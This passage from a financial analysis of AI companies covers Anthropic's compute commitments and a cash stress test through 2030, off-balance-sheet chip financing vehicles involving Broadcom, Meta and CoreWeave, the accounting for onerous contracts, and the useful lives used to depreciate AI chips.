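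The cash figures are clearer. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion a year earlier. The company held $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June. By the end of September it had $146.6 billion of liquidity, including a credit line it could draw on. It then sold 956,351,354 shares of its own at $83 in the IPO, raising about $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

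### A stress test through 2030

The following test applies three levels of revenue to the payments that Anthropic has already agreed to make. It is not a forecast, and it rests on these assumptions:

- Revenue moves to its new level on 1 October 2026 and stays there through 2030. In the growth case it is 50% above the third-quarter rate, and in the bad case 30% below it.
- Customers pay when they use the service.
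- Anthropic makes every committed payment on time, spreads the payments evenly within each period and buys no compute beyond them.
- Other cash costs are $15 billion a year in every case. In the second quarter, adjusted costs were about $9.4 billion, including $5.6 billion of compute, which leaves $3.8 billion a quarter.
- Anthropic starts with $226.0 billion, made up of its September liquidity and the IPO money. It can draw the whole credit line.
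- It pays no tax, earns no interest, repays no debt and raises no more money.

| $ billion | Revenue up 50% | Revenue flat | Revenue down 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, year to September 2027 | 101.7 | 67.8 | 47.5 |
| Committed payments | −70.7 | −70.7 | −70.7 |
| Other cash costs | −15.0 | −15.0 | −15.0 |
| **Surplus or shortfall for the year** | **+16.0** | **−17.9** | **−38.2** |
| Cash and credit left in September 2027 | 242.0 | 208.1 | 187.8 |
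| Shortfall, October 2027 to December 2030 | −99.0 | −209.2 | −275.4 |
| **Cash and credit left at the end of 2030** | **143.0** | **−1.1** | **−87.6** |

Anthropic easily covers its commitments in the first year in all three cases. Even if revenue immediately fell by 30%, it would still have more than $180 billion.

The risk of running out of money comes later, between October 2027 and the end of 2030, when Anthropic's committed payments average about $117 billion a year. If revenue stays flat, the company's money runs out almost exactly at the end of 2030, and if revenue falls by 30%, it runs out around the end of 2029. To cover the payments and its other costs from sales, Anthropic would need about $132 billion of revenue a year, nearly double the third-quarter rate. It would reach that if revenue grew 47% a quarter for two more quarters.

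A company in the bad case could try to get out of some contracts before its money ran out. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) also reports $213.8 billion of conditional or terminable commitments. These make up about a quarter of the payments due after the first year. If that share is the same every year and Anthropic gets out of half of these commitments, it would save $47.6 billion by the end of 2030.

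Anthropic could also rent out capacity it no longer needs, as SpaceX does when it rents chips to Anthropic. If its contracts allowed this and it resold a fifth of the remaining capacity for half of what it pays, it would recover another $33.3 billion. Together, the two measures reduce the $87.6 billion shortfall to about $7 billion, which a company of this size could probably borrow. But half price may be too optimistic if many other companies are trying to get rid of chips at the same time.

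Some of the test's assumptions are generous. Lenders usually attach conditions to a credit line, so it may not be available when revenue is falling. A growing company would also need more staff and probably more compute. Anthropic's November filing estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of compute payments that are not included in its total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The test is harsh in other ways, because it leaves out a separate $26 billion share placement that EconoTimes reported before the IPO and the underwriters' option to buy another 147 million shares, worth about $12.2 billion at the offering price.

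Revenue is also quite unlikely to change once and then stay the same for four years. I put the most weight on the result for flat revenue because it shows how long the cash would last.

### Reasons to expect more revenue

Anthropic seems to have had more demand than it could serve, since a company with idle chips would probably not have paid extra for so much short-term compute. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will need even more compute than it has committed to buy. If so, the contracts are an advantage, because compute is scarce and a rival that waited may not be able to get it.

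Parekh calculates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, partly because research costs do not have to rise with every new customer.

That ratio probably got worse in the third quarter. Adjusted costs rose by about $5 billion between the two quarters, and if most of the increase was for compute, Anthropic spent roughly 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on it. The company expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper capacity as its dedicated facilities open, so some of the increase may be temporary.

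Anthropic's cash is the strongest part of the optimistic case. Mowshowitz points out that the company had raised $141 billion by the time it filed and still had $131 billion of it, so it had built a very large business while spending little of its investors' money.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that the company has to arrange compute years before it knows how much revenue the compute will bring in. It loses customers to competitors if it buys too little and may be unable to pay if it buys too much. He said Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth outcome near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes. The company would expect its revenue to exceed that level about nine times in ten.

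This rule is sensible, but it is less reassuring than it first appears. Anthropic's commitments have grown more than eightfold since the end of 2025, and we can't tell from his remarks whether the company applied the same rule to the new contracts. If it did, its low-growth forecast must either include a lot of growth or rely on spending most of the cash. A 10th-percentile estimate is also only as reliable as the forecast it comes from, and nobody has much experience forecasting a business that grew twelvefold in one year.

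### Falling prices and customers who leave together

A fall in token prices could hurt Anthropic more than the loss of some customers. If customers who provide 30% of revenue leave, the company can resell or reuse the computing capacity that served them. If prices fall by 30% and usage stays the same, Anthropic loses as much revenue but frees no capacity. It would have to sell about 43% more tokens to recover the lost revenue, which would take more compute unless its models need less compute per token.

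Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is less than 4% of third-quarter revenue, and higher usage more than made up for it. Lower prices can also attract customers who could not afford the service before, so a price cut need not reduce revenue.

Competitors affect both prices and demand. Mowshowitz attributes the slower third quarter partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to a strong new model from OpenAI. Business customers who pay by the token can move some of their work to another developer without breaking a contract. If Anthropic fell behind for a year, it could lose a lot of revenue even while the overall market kept growing. But it could probably then resell its compute at a good price, perhaps to the competitor that had taken its customers.

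A fall in demand across the whole AI industry would be much worse. Anthropic would lose revenue just as other developers were trying to resell their own computing capacity and investors were reluctant to buy new shares. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported that shares in CoreWeave and two other companies that rent out AI compute fell by more than 30% in October 2026, while investors were comparing spending on AI infrastructure with the revenue it brings in.

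Anthropic's partners would add to the problem. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its suppliers, investors, competitors and customers, as Forlini describes. A cloud company whose own AI business was shrinking might buy less from Anthropic and be less willing to invest in it. But the company would also have a strong reason to renegotiate with Anthropic, because a supplier gains little from driving one of its largest customers into bankruptcy.

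Cash is the most dependable of the three ways to close the gap in the stress test, because Anthropic controls it. Resale would raise less money in the same conditions that would make it necessary, and renegotiation depends on the suppliers.

### When a bad contract becomes a loss

If demand fell, it could take years under US accounting rules for the expected losses on these contracts to appear in Anthropic's accounts.

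US accounting standards have no general requirement to record a loss when a contract for services becomes unprofitable. Under ASC 420, the standard on exit costs, a company records a liability when it ends the contract under its terms, or when it stops using what it is paying for. Until then, it records the cost as it receives the service. A stricter rule applies to firm commitments to buy inventory, but compute that a developer uses itself isn't inventory.

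The international standard, IAS 37, requires companies to record a liability earlier. A contract is onerous if the unavoidable costs of meeting it exceed the benefits the company expects from it. The company must then record a provision, a liability of uncertain timing or amount, equal to the lower of the net cost of carrying out the contract and the cost of getting released from it.

Larch, the small developer with the $200 million cloud contract, illustrates the difference. The contract costs $50 million a year for four years, starting in year two. At the end of year two, demand drops, and Larch expects the capacity to bring in only $30 million a year after the other costs of serving customers. Carrying on would cost a net $20 million a year, or $60 million over the remaining three years. The cloud company would release Larch for $70 million, so carrying on is cheaper. The results below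 leave out discounting.

| Loss from the contract ($ million) | End of year two | Year three | Year four | Year five | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International rules (IAS 37) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| US rules, if Larch keeps using the capacity | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Larch pays the same cash and loses the same total under both accounting rules. But under IAS 37, investors see the whole expected loss when demand drops, while under US rules it appears gradually over three years.

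Now suppose demand disappears at the end of year three. If Larch shuts down the service and can't resell the capacity, US rules require it to record a liability at once for the remaining payments, which total $100 million before discounting. If Larch gives the capacity to its researchers instead, it records no such liability, because it is still using the capacity. An AI developer can nearly always find an experiment to run on spare chips, so US rules may never require it to record an early loss, even if the experiments are worth far less than the chips cost.

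The US approach has a practical advantage because managers don't have to predict a contract's benefits years ahead. Managers who signed a contract are likely to be optimistic about it, and an IAS 37 provision is only as reliable as their estimate. IAS 37 also doesn't require a provision merely because compute has become cheaper elsewhere, since a contract is not onerous if the developer still earns more from the capacity than it pays.

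Anthropic would be a difficult case under IAS 37. Its software moves work between different chips and cloud companies, according to Forlini, so it could be hard to tell which revenue belongs to which contract. As long as Anthropic takes in more than it spends on compute overall, it would probably not have to record a provision for most of these contracts.

Once a lease has begun, both US and international accounting rules can require the tenant to write down the asset it recorded for the lease if that asset has lost too much value. IAS 37, an international standard, also covers a lease that becomes onerous before it begins. Anthropic, as a US company, would generally record no loss on its leases before they started, even if it no longer needed the space or the chips.

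Investors in a US company therefore have to look for warnings outside the financial statements, mainly in the discussion of known trends under Item 303. The most useful figure managers could disclose there is the share of contracted capacity that customers are using.

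## Finding debt held by separate companies

Some of the rent that Anthropic has promised to pay will go to separate companies that borrow money to buy its chips. Anthropic doesn't owe those loans, but the lenders are relying on its rent to be repaid. A reader who checks only the debt on a company's own balance sheet will miss this kind of borrowing.

### How a special-purpose vehicle works

A special-purpose vehicle is a company that exists only to own particular assets and borrow against them. It usually has no staff. Epoch AI, a group that researches AI trends, explains that the financing of Anthropic's chips starts with Anthropic's promise to lease them, because investors agree to lend on the basis of that lease.

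Suppose Larch, the invented developer, wants to use chips that cost $100 million without buying them.

1. Larch signs a five-year lease with a new vehicle at $25 million a year.
2. An investment firm puts $10 million into the vehicle and becomes its owner. Lenders who have read the lease put in $90 million at 8% interest.
3. The vehicle buys the chips and hands them over to Larch.
4. Each year, $22.5 million of the rent goes to the lenders, which is enough to repay the loan with interest in five years. The owner keeps the other $2.5 million.
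5. When the lease ends, the vehicle has no debt and still owns the chips.

If Larch stops paying, the lenders can take the chips and sell them. Nobody else has a claim on the vehicle, so the lenders don't have to share the proceeds with the investment firm's creditors or Larch's.

Lenders may still want more protection than used chips as collateral and a young company's promise to pay. A stronger company can then guarantee part of the debt. Bankers call this credit enhancement, and Semafor compares it to parents cosigning the lease on a first apartment.

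### Who has to put the vehicle on its balance sheet

A company that controls another must consolidate it, which means adding the other company's assets and debts to its own accounts. Control normally comes with a majority of the votes. That test works badly when contracts settle almost all of a company's decisions in advance, and the energy company Enron exploited this weakness before it collapsed in 2001. The Financial Accounting Standards Board responded in 2003 with special rules, now part of ASC 810, for "variable interest entities". These are companies that have too little equity to finance themselves without further support, or whose owners lack the usual powers of owners.

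A company has to consolidate such an entity if it meets both of these conditions:

- It has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's economic performance.
- It has to absorb losses, or has a right to benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

Larch's vehicle buys chips and may later have to sell them or find another tenant. If the investment firm makes those decisions, Larch doesn't consolidate the vehicle, even though Larch provides all of the vehicle's income. Paying ordinary rent doesn't usually count as absorbing the vehicle's losses. Promising to make up any fall in the chips' value might count, and so might holding an option to buy them at a fixed price. If Larch made such a promise and also decided when to sell the chips, it would probably have to consolidate the vehicle.

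The decision can make surprisingly little difference to how much Larch appears to owe. The table assumes that Larch discounts its rent at 10%.

| Larch's balance sheet when the chips arrive ($ million) | Consolidated | Not consolidated, five-year lease | Not consolidated, two-year lease with options to renew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, or the right to use them | 100 | 94.8 | 43.4 |
| Loan | 90 | 0 | 0 |
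| Lease liability | 0 | 94.8 | 43.4 |
| Investment firm's stake | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With a five-year lease, Larch keeps the loan off its balance sheet but records a lease liability of about the same size. It can keep most of the obligation off its balance sheet only if the lease is much shorter than the loan. Lenders would rarely accept such a short lease without a guarantee, so a short lease on an expensive asset is a good reason to look for a guarantee.

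### The vehicle that buys Anthropic's chips

On 9 June 2026, Broadcom (2026) announced a financing programme with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. It is meant to pay for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2028 for AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. In the first deal, worth $35 billion, a separate company buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.

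Quartz (2026) gives the debt terms. The equity figure comes from 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

| Source of money | Amount ($ billion) | Interest rate | Broadcom's backing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 notes | 6.0 | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 notes | 24.0 | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes | 4.5 | 8.5% | No |
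| Equity from Atlas SP, part of Apollo | 0.8 | None | No |

Broadcom's backing made the deal much cheaper. At the B notes' rate, the A2 notes would cost an extra $660 million in interest in a full year, before any repayment. Broadcom's backing explains only part of that difference, because the B notes also carry a higher rate to compensate their holders for being paid last.

Before the deal closed, Smalera noted reports that it was meant to stay off Anthropic's balance sheet. That is accurate for the vehicle's notes, assuming Anthropic doesn't consolidate the vehicle, but it is a poor description of what Anthropic will owe. If the notes cost about 6% on average and the rent repays them in full, the rent has to come to at least $8.2 billion a year:

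34.5 × 0.06 / (1 − 1.06^−5) ≈ $8.2 billion

Five years of that rent has a present value of $34.5 billion at a 6% discount rate, or about $31.9 billion at 9%. Anthropic will record lease liabilities of roughly that size as the chips arrive. Until then, the rent counts toward its leases that have not yet commenced.

The other parties to the deal each report only their own part in it. In July 2026, before Anthropic had published any accounts, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* reconstructed the deal from those parties' filings.

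| Party | Part in the deal | What it reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vehicle | Owns the chips and owes the notes | Nothing to the public, since it sold the notes privately |
| Broadcom | Supplies the chip systems and guarantees the senior notes | A maximum exposure of $29 billion, for "a customer" |
| Google | Sells chips and owns about 14% of Anthropic | The sale, within a cloud backlog of $462.3 billion |
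| Apollo | Owns the vehicle and holds some of its notes | The notes, within broad classes of securities |
| Anthropic | Leases the chips | The lease |

Broadcom disclosed the $29 billion guarantee in the note on subsequent events in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 3 May. US rules require a guarantor to state the most it could have to pay, without discounting and before subtracting anything it might recover. The senior notes total $30 billion, slightly more than the guarantee, possibly because of timing. Broadcom's exposure grows as it delivers the chips and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent, so it might never reach the full $30 billion.

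### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying

If Anthropic misses its rent for long enough, the vehicle sells the chips. 董 reports that Broadcom must then cover any remaining shortfall on the A1 and A2 notes in full. Broadcom can also take over the lease, as Cape Fear Advisors found in its filing, and could then find another customer instead of selling used chips in a hurry.

Suppose Anthropic stops paying after two years. For simplicity, assume that the vehicle borrowed all the money on the first day, pays 6% on every note and repays them all at the same pace. It still owes about $21.9 billion, with $19.0 billion on the senior notes and $2.9 billion on the B notes. If the vehicle recovers nothing from Anthropic, the losses depend on the price of the chips.

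| Sale price of the chips ($ billion) | Broadcom pays | B noteholders lose | Left for the vehicle's owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |

Holders of the senior notes lose nothing in any of these cases unless Broadcom also fails to pay. That is slightly more likely than Broadcom's size suggests, because the same events would hurt both companies. Anthropic would most likely default after demand for AI had fallen, and used chips would then be cheap and new ones hard to sell. Anthropic is also expected to be Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

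张 reports in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？* that if Anthropic pays for the full five years, the vehicle repays the notes in full over that period, so Broadcom's exposure falls to zero. The vehicle then owns the chips free of debt, and any money from selling or re-leasing them goes to Atlas SP, unless the lease gives Anthropic a right to buy them. 董 describes the chips' long-term value as a second source of repayment for lenders. If 张 is right about the repayments, lenders need that value only if Anthropic defaults early.

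### A larger vehicle, and a loan from Broadcom

On 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic's S-1 became public, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a second vehicle, worth $63 billion, for chips due from 2027. Its first-lien debt has the first claim on the chips, and its second-lien debt, from Blackstone, is repaid afterwards. Broadcom guarantees an amount equal to the first-lien debt, up to $43 billion according to *브로드컴 ② 430억달러 보증 부담에도 월가 "위험 제한적, 상승 여력 크다* (김, 2026). Investors are providing about $20 billion without Broadcom's protection, compared with $5.3 billion in the first deal. They seem to have become more willing to rely on Anthropic alone.

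Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. Under an agreement that Rijo found among the exhibits to the S-1, Anthropic can pay its quarterly chip rent to Broadcom with notes instead of cash, up to $42 billion in total. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while it is in breach of the agreement. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it in cash, so a $1 billion note at 9% would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

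These notes would be Anthropic's own debt, and Broadcom could convert them into Anthropic shares. They would also make Anthropic's cash flow look better than its business, since the company could use chips for years without paying cash for them. KSL reports that Anthropic didn't expect to issue any notes before its IPO. The first public accounts would therefore have shown no liability for the notes, only a description of the agreement.

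The facility offers less protection than its size suggests. Anthropic warned that certain defaults could make a large part of its rent due at once and also limit its use of the notes to pay that rent.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

The second vehicle in Larch's table, with its short lease and long loan, resembles the financing of Hyperion, a campus Meta is building in Louisiana. In October 2025, Meta moved the project into a joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of it and Meta owns 20%. Bond investors provided $27.3 billion through a vehicle called Beignet Investor, and the bonds run until 2049.

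Meta will lease the whole campus for an initial four years, starting in 2029, and can then renew for four years at a time, up to 20 years in total. Few investors would lend until 2049 against a four-year lease, so Meta also guaranteed the value of the campus for its first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves during that time and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta has to pay the difference, up to a cap.

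Suppose Meta leaves after four years, when the agreed amount is $25 billion and the campus is worth $17 billion (both figures are invented). Meta would owe the $8 billion difference on top of the rent it had already paid. Yet Meta's initial lease commitment of about $12.3 billion is less than half of the venture's debt.

Meta decided not to consolidate the venture. The second part of the test does little to support that decision, because a guarantee this large clearly exposes Meta to significant losses, so the argument is about power. Meta manages the construction, will run the site and is the only tenant, so it can seem to direct everything that matters. In Meta's favour, an 80% owner would normally expect a decisive say over selling the campus or finding a new tenant, and a tenant that decides whether to renew is not managing its landlord's business. Both positions are reasonable. Ernst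 & Young, Meta's auditor, identified the judgment as a critical audit matter in its report on the 2025 accounts but gave Meta a clean opinion.

Bond investors were less divided. 董 reports that the bonds traded at about the same level as Meta's own, which means that investors treated Meta as the company that would ultimately pay. By the same reasoning, most of the $27.3 billion belongs in an estimate of Meta's economic debts.

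In the Anthropic deal, by contrast, the lease lasts as long as the notes, so Anthropic's lease liability will cover nearly all of the vehicle's debt. And the guarantee comes from a supplier, Broadcom, instead of the tenant, so Anthropic's accounts can be complete without showing how much Broadcom could lose.

### CoreWeave's debt, and the venture beside it

CoreWeave also borrows through separate companies, but it owns and consolidates them, so most of the debt is on its balance sheet. It had $25.1 billion of debt on 31 March 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors, up from $21.4 billion three months earlier. It then borrowed $4.0 billion in April and about $3.5 billion in June. If it had repaid nothing and borrowed nothing else, its debt would have reached about $32.6 billion by the end of June.

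| Borrowing | Amount | Interest rate | What lenders rely on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed-draw term loans, 31 March 2026 | $11.8 billion | Up to 15% | Chips and customer contracts |
| Convertible notes, April 2026 | $4.0 billion | 1.75% | CoreWeave's own credit, plus the right to convert into shares |
| Dollar notes, June 2026 | $1.25 billion | 9.625% | CoreWeave's own credit |
| Euro notes, June 2026 | €2.0 billion | 8.5% | CoreWeave's own credit |

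CoreWeave draws the term loans in stages as it buys equipment. A subsidiary holds the chips and the customer's contract and borrows against both. The lenders can normally claim only what that subsidiary owns. This arrangement resembles Larch's vehicle, except that CoreWeave owns the borrower.

Many of the customers behind these contracts have much better credit ratings than CoreWeave, which is rated below investment grade. Loans that depend on a strong customer's payments can therefore be cheaper than the June notes. But security doesn't guarantee a low rate, and the most expensive borrowing on CoreWeave's balance sheet in March was one of the secured loans. The convertible notes are cheap because lenders accept less interest in return for a chance to profit from the shares.

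CoreWeave recorded $536 million of interest expense in the first quarter of 2026. It added another $97 million of interest to the cost of assets it was still building, which keeps that amount out of the income statement for now. The total of $633 million was about 30% of the quarter's revenue.

Some of CoreWeave's projects are harder to find. It owns 15% of one data-centre joint venture, and a developer owns the other 85%. CoreWeave manages the construction and the property, will be the main tenant for 15 years and guarantees up to $95 million. It may also have to fund construction if the venture can't borrow enough elsewhere. CoreWeave concluded that it does not have to consolidate the venture, and Deloitte named that judgment a critical audit matter.

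Much like Meta at Hyperion, CoreWeave is a minority owner that manages the project, rents it and guarantees part of it. The $95 million is small compared with $25.1 billion of debt. The possible duty to fund construction deserves more attention, because CoreWeave would have to pay just when lenders had lost interest in the project.

In another arrangement, CoreWeave sold $116 million of infrastructure to a company that is building a data centre for it. Because CoreWeave still controls those assets, the rules required it to account for the sale as a loan, at an interest rate of 15%, so the debt appears in its own accounts. CoreWeave is also that company's customer and has agreed to lend it up to $305 million at 13%.

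Landlords also borrow against CoreWeave's promises to pay rent. In June 2026, a subsidiary of Prime Data Centers was seeking about $850 million from bond investors for a building that CoreWeave will rent over 15 years for a total of about $2.2 billion. The bonds are the landlord's debt, so CoreWeave's accounts will show only the lease.

### How OpenAI could show almost no debt

OpenAI could keep more debt off its balance sheet than either CoreWeave or Anthropic. It buys most of its compute from companies that borrow to build the data centres. If its contracts count as services, it records neither the chips nor the loans. It could publish a balance sheet with almost no debt while its suppliers owe tens of billions of dollars that they can repay only if OpenAI pays them.

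OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified, fit this pattern. According to capefearadvisors, they show that OpenAI had $34 billion of costs and paid about half of that to Microsoft. Microsoft can fund data centres from its own profits, but some of OpenAI's newer suppliers can't. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's partners had taken on or were arranging about $100 billion of debt.

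OpenAI is not legally responsible for that debt unless it has guaranteed some of it. But it pays the interest indirectly, through the price of compute. In the earlier single-chip example, about 17% of the developer's first-year bill covered interest on the rental company's loan.

When suppliers do the borrowing, OpenAI can try to renegotiate with them if its revenue falls. Suppliers that want to keep OpenAI as a customer are usually more flexible than bondholders. But a supplier with too much debt can fail before it delivers the capacity, even if OpenAI has paid every bill.

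### The notes to read first

A prospectus can run to several hundred pages, but most of the evidence about outside debt is in a few notes to the accounts.

| Note | What to look for | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantees | The maximum payment, what triggers it and how much the company has recorded as a liability | Broadcom's $29 billion maximum |
| Variable interest entities | The company's maximum loss and its reason for not consolidating | CoreWeave's 15% joint venture |
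| Subsequent events | Loans, leases and guarantees signed after the balance-sheet date | CoreWeave's $4.0 billion of convertible notes |
| Restricted cash | Who can claim the money, and whether the company may have to add more | Anthropic's deposit for Broadcom |

The maximum in a guarantee note is a poor guide to the likely cost. The amount recorded as a liability is usually much smaller because it depends on how likely the company is to have to pay. Readers need both figures, and they need to know whose debt it is. Broadcom's note omits Anthropic's name, although Broadcom named Anthropic in its own announcement of the deal.

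Restricted cash is easy to overlook because companies often show it close to their ordinary cash. KSL reports that Anthropic put money into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 and may have to add to it. CoreWeave had $777 million of restricted cash in March and $2.2 billion it could spend freely. Adding the two together would have overstated its available cash by about a third.

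Suppliers can also guarantee an AI company's obligations. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's cloud and chip suppliers have provided capital or credit support for its build-out. According to 张, who cites The Information, Google backs the leases on five of Anthropic's data-centre sites. This makes it easier for Anthropic to get space now, but a landlord that accepted Anthropic because of Google's guarantee may want a guarantor for the next building too.

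### How rating agencies adjust for leases and guarantees

Credit-rating agencies make their own adjustments to the debt figure in a company's accounts. S&P and Moody's generally add lease liabilities, including those for operating leases. For CoreWeave at the end of 2025, adding operating leases raises debt by 38%, to $29.6 billion. Fitch treats rent as an ordinary running cost in most industries and makes a similar adjustment only where leasing is central to the business. Two agencies can therefore publish different debt ratios for the same company even when they agree on the facts.

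Rating agencies use more judgment with guarantees. An agency will usually count guaranteed debt as the guarantor's own if the guarantor will probably have to pay it, and may leave it out if the borrower is financially strong or the collateral is good. 张 reports that S&P considered the first Anthropic deal slightly negative for Broadcom's credit, a much milder response than adding the whole amount to Broadcom's debt.

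Broadcom had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion of cash in early May 2026. Counting the $29 billion guarantee in full would raise its debt by 45%, and adding the second guarantee would bring the total to $137 billion, more than double the reported figure. This total is a useful upper limit and shows how much two deals in five months have added to Broadcom's possible obligations. It is too high as a forecast, because the two guarantees won't both be at their maximum for long and the chips will be worth something. Wall Street analysts also see the risk as limited, according to 김.

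These adjustments still leave out cloud contracts and leases that haven't begun. An agency can consider these commitments when it chooses a rating, but they won't appear in its adjusted debt figure.

### Whether these structures conceal debt

These deals are hard to follow. Cape Fear Advisors had to search several companies' filings to find the size of Broadcom's guarantee, and the filing that gave the figure didn't name Anthropic. 张 cites a *Financial Times* report that some investors who considered lending in the first deal could not see Anthropic's financial data and had to decide based largely on Broadcom's guarantee and the value of the chips.

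The companies have good evidence against the charge that they hid the debt. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone announced the first deal and named Anthropic as the tenant. Broadcom disclosed its maximum exposure in a filing, and Anthropic later published the terms of its chip lease. Cape Fear Advisors concluded that every party had followed the rules. Enron, by contrast, used separate companies to hide losses and misled investors about its dealings with those companies.

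The lenders are professionals who chose the risk. Buyers of the B notes get 8.5% because nobody guarantees the notes, and some investors looked at the deal and declined. If the chips turn out to be worth little, most of the loss falls on the lenders. Anthropic's shareholders may even be better off than if the company had borrowed the money itself, because the vehicle's lenders have no direct claim on Anthropic beyond what it owes under the lease.

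That argument is weaker for people who bear the risk indirectly. Athene, an insurance company that Apollo owns, bought some of the A2 notes, but its customers did not choose to finance AI chips. Broadcom's shareholders did not vote on the guarantee. Both groups rely on managers to judge a risk that depends heavily on one young company.

The Anthropic vehicles' debt is therefore not concealed, but it could easily be disclosed better. The rules allow a tenant to add a paragraph to its lease note listing each vehicle's name, debt and guarantor, and the end dates of its lease and loan. The charge of concealment is stronger against Hyperion, where a four-year lease leaves more than half of the debt out of Meta's lease commitment, and a reader has to understand the guarantee to see why investors were willing to lend for so long.

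## Judging how many years AI chips should be depreciated over

If Anthropic stopped paying its rent, Broadcom and the vehicle's lenders would lose less the more value the used chips had kept. Companies that own their chips have to judge that value when they start using them, because that is when they choose the useful life over which to depreciate them. A difference of one or two years can turn a reported profit into a loss.

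### What a longer life does to profit

Most companies use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year:

yearly depreciation = (cost − residual value) / useful life

An asset's residual value is what the company expects to get for it after use. A company that buys $10 billion of chips and assumes no residual value records depreciation of $1.67 billion a year over six years, $2.50 billion over four or $3.33 billion over three.

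The total expense for the chips is $10 billion whatever useful life the company chooses, but choosing too long a life makes reported profit too high at first and too low later. If the company scraps the chips after three years of a six-year schedule, it has to write off the $5 billion, half the cost, that is still on its balance sheet.

| Expense ($ billion) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Years 4 to 6 | Total |
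| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-year life, chips last six years | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| Six-year life, chips scrapped after three | 1.67 | 1.67 | 6.67 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Three-year life, chips last three years | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 | 10.00 |

A company that notices the problem earlier can shorten the life. It then spreads the remaining cost over the new remaining life and leaves its past results unchanged. If it decided after two years that the chips would last only four in total, it would have $6.67 billion left to charge over two years, or $3.33 billion a year. A company that had expected four years from the start would charge only $2.50 billion a year. The higher charge partly makes up for charging too little in the first two years, so it is a poor measure of what the chips cost to use. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) regards this as one of two real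 weaknesses in the accounting.

Cooper is also concerned that US rules, unlike international ones, don't require a company to depreciate the significant parts of an asset separately. If the $10 billion bought $7 billion of chips that last four years and $3 billion of racks and cabling that last ten, depreciation would be $2.05 billion a year on separate schedules, compared with $1.67 billion on a single six-year schedule.

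Residual value can narrow the gap in annual depreciation between a short useful life and a long one. If the company planned to sell the chips for $4 billion after three years, it would record $2.0 billion of depreciation a year, a fifth more than on the six-year schedule.

### Why companies stop using chips

A chip can wear out, so that it fails or makes too many errors. It can become obsolete, because newer chips do the same work for less money and electricity. It can also earn less, because customers will no longer pay as much to use it. Rental prices often fall because of obsolescence, but a glut of chips would also lower them.

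An obsolete chip may still be worth running. If it rents for $1 an hour and costs $0.40 an hour to run, its owner makes $0.60 an hour by keeping it on, however good the new chips are. When electricity is scarce, replacing it may be better, because a new chip could generate more revenue from the same power.

These distinctions matter because each side in the argument over chip lives tends to use the evidence that suits it. Rajgopal (2026), an accounting professor, argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earned enough. A company could depreciate a chip over a sensible number of years and still have paid too much for it.

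### The lives that companies use

None of the large buyers reports AI chips as a separate category, so the useful lives in this table cover servers in general, often with networking equipment. Amazon's figures come from the filings in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Most of the other current lives come from Sean's *GPU Depreciation Explained* (2026), and SpaceX's comes from its *S-1/A*.

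| Company | Useful life | Changes of estimate | Stated effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | Servers from 5 to 6 in January 2024; some equipment back to 5 in January 2025 | Net income $2.5 billion higher in 2024, then $1.0 billion lower in 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | From 4 to 6 in July 2022 | Net income $3.0 billion higher in the year to June 2023 |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | Servers from 4 to 6 in January 2023 | Net income $3.0 billion higher in 2023 |
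| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Most to 5.5 in January 2025 | Net income $2.59 billion higher in 2025 |
| Oracle | 6 years | From 5 to 6 in the year to May 2025 | Lower operating expenses |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | From 5 to 6 in January 2023 | Expenses $20 million lower in 2023 |
| Nebius | 4 years in 2025 | — | — |
| SpaceX | 5 to 6 years | — | — |

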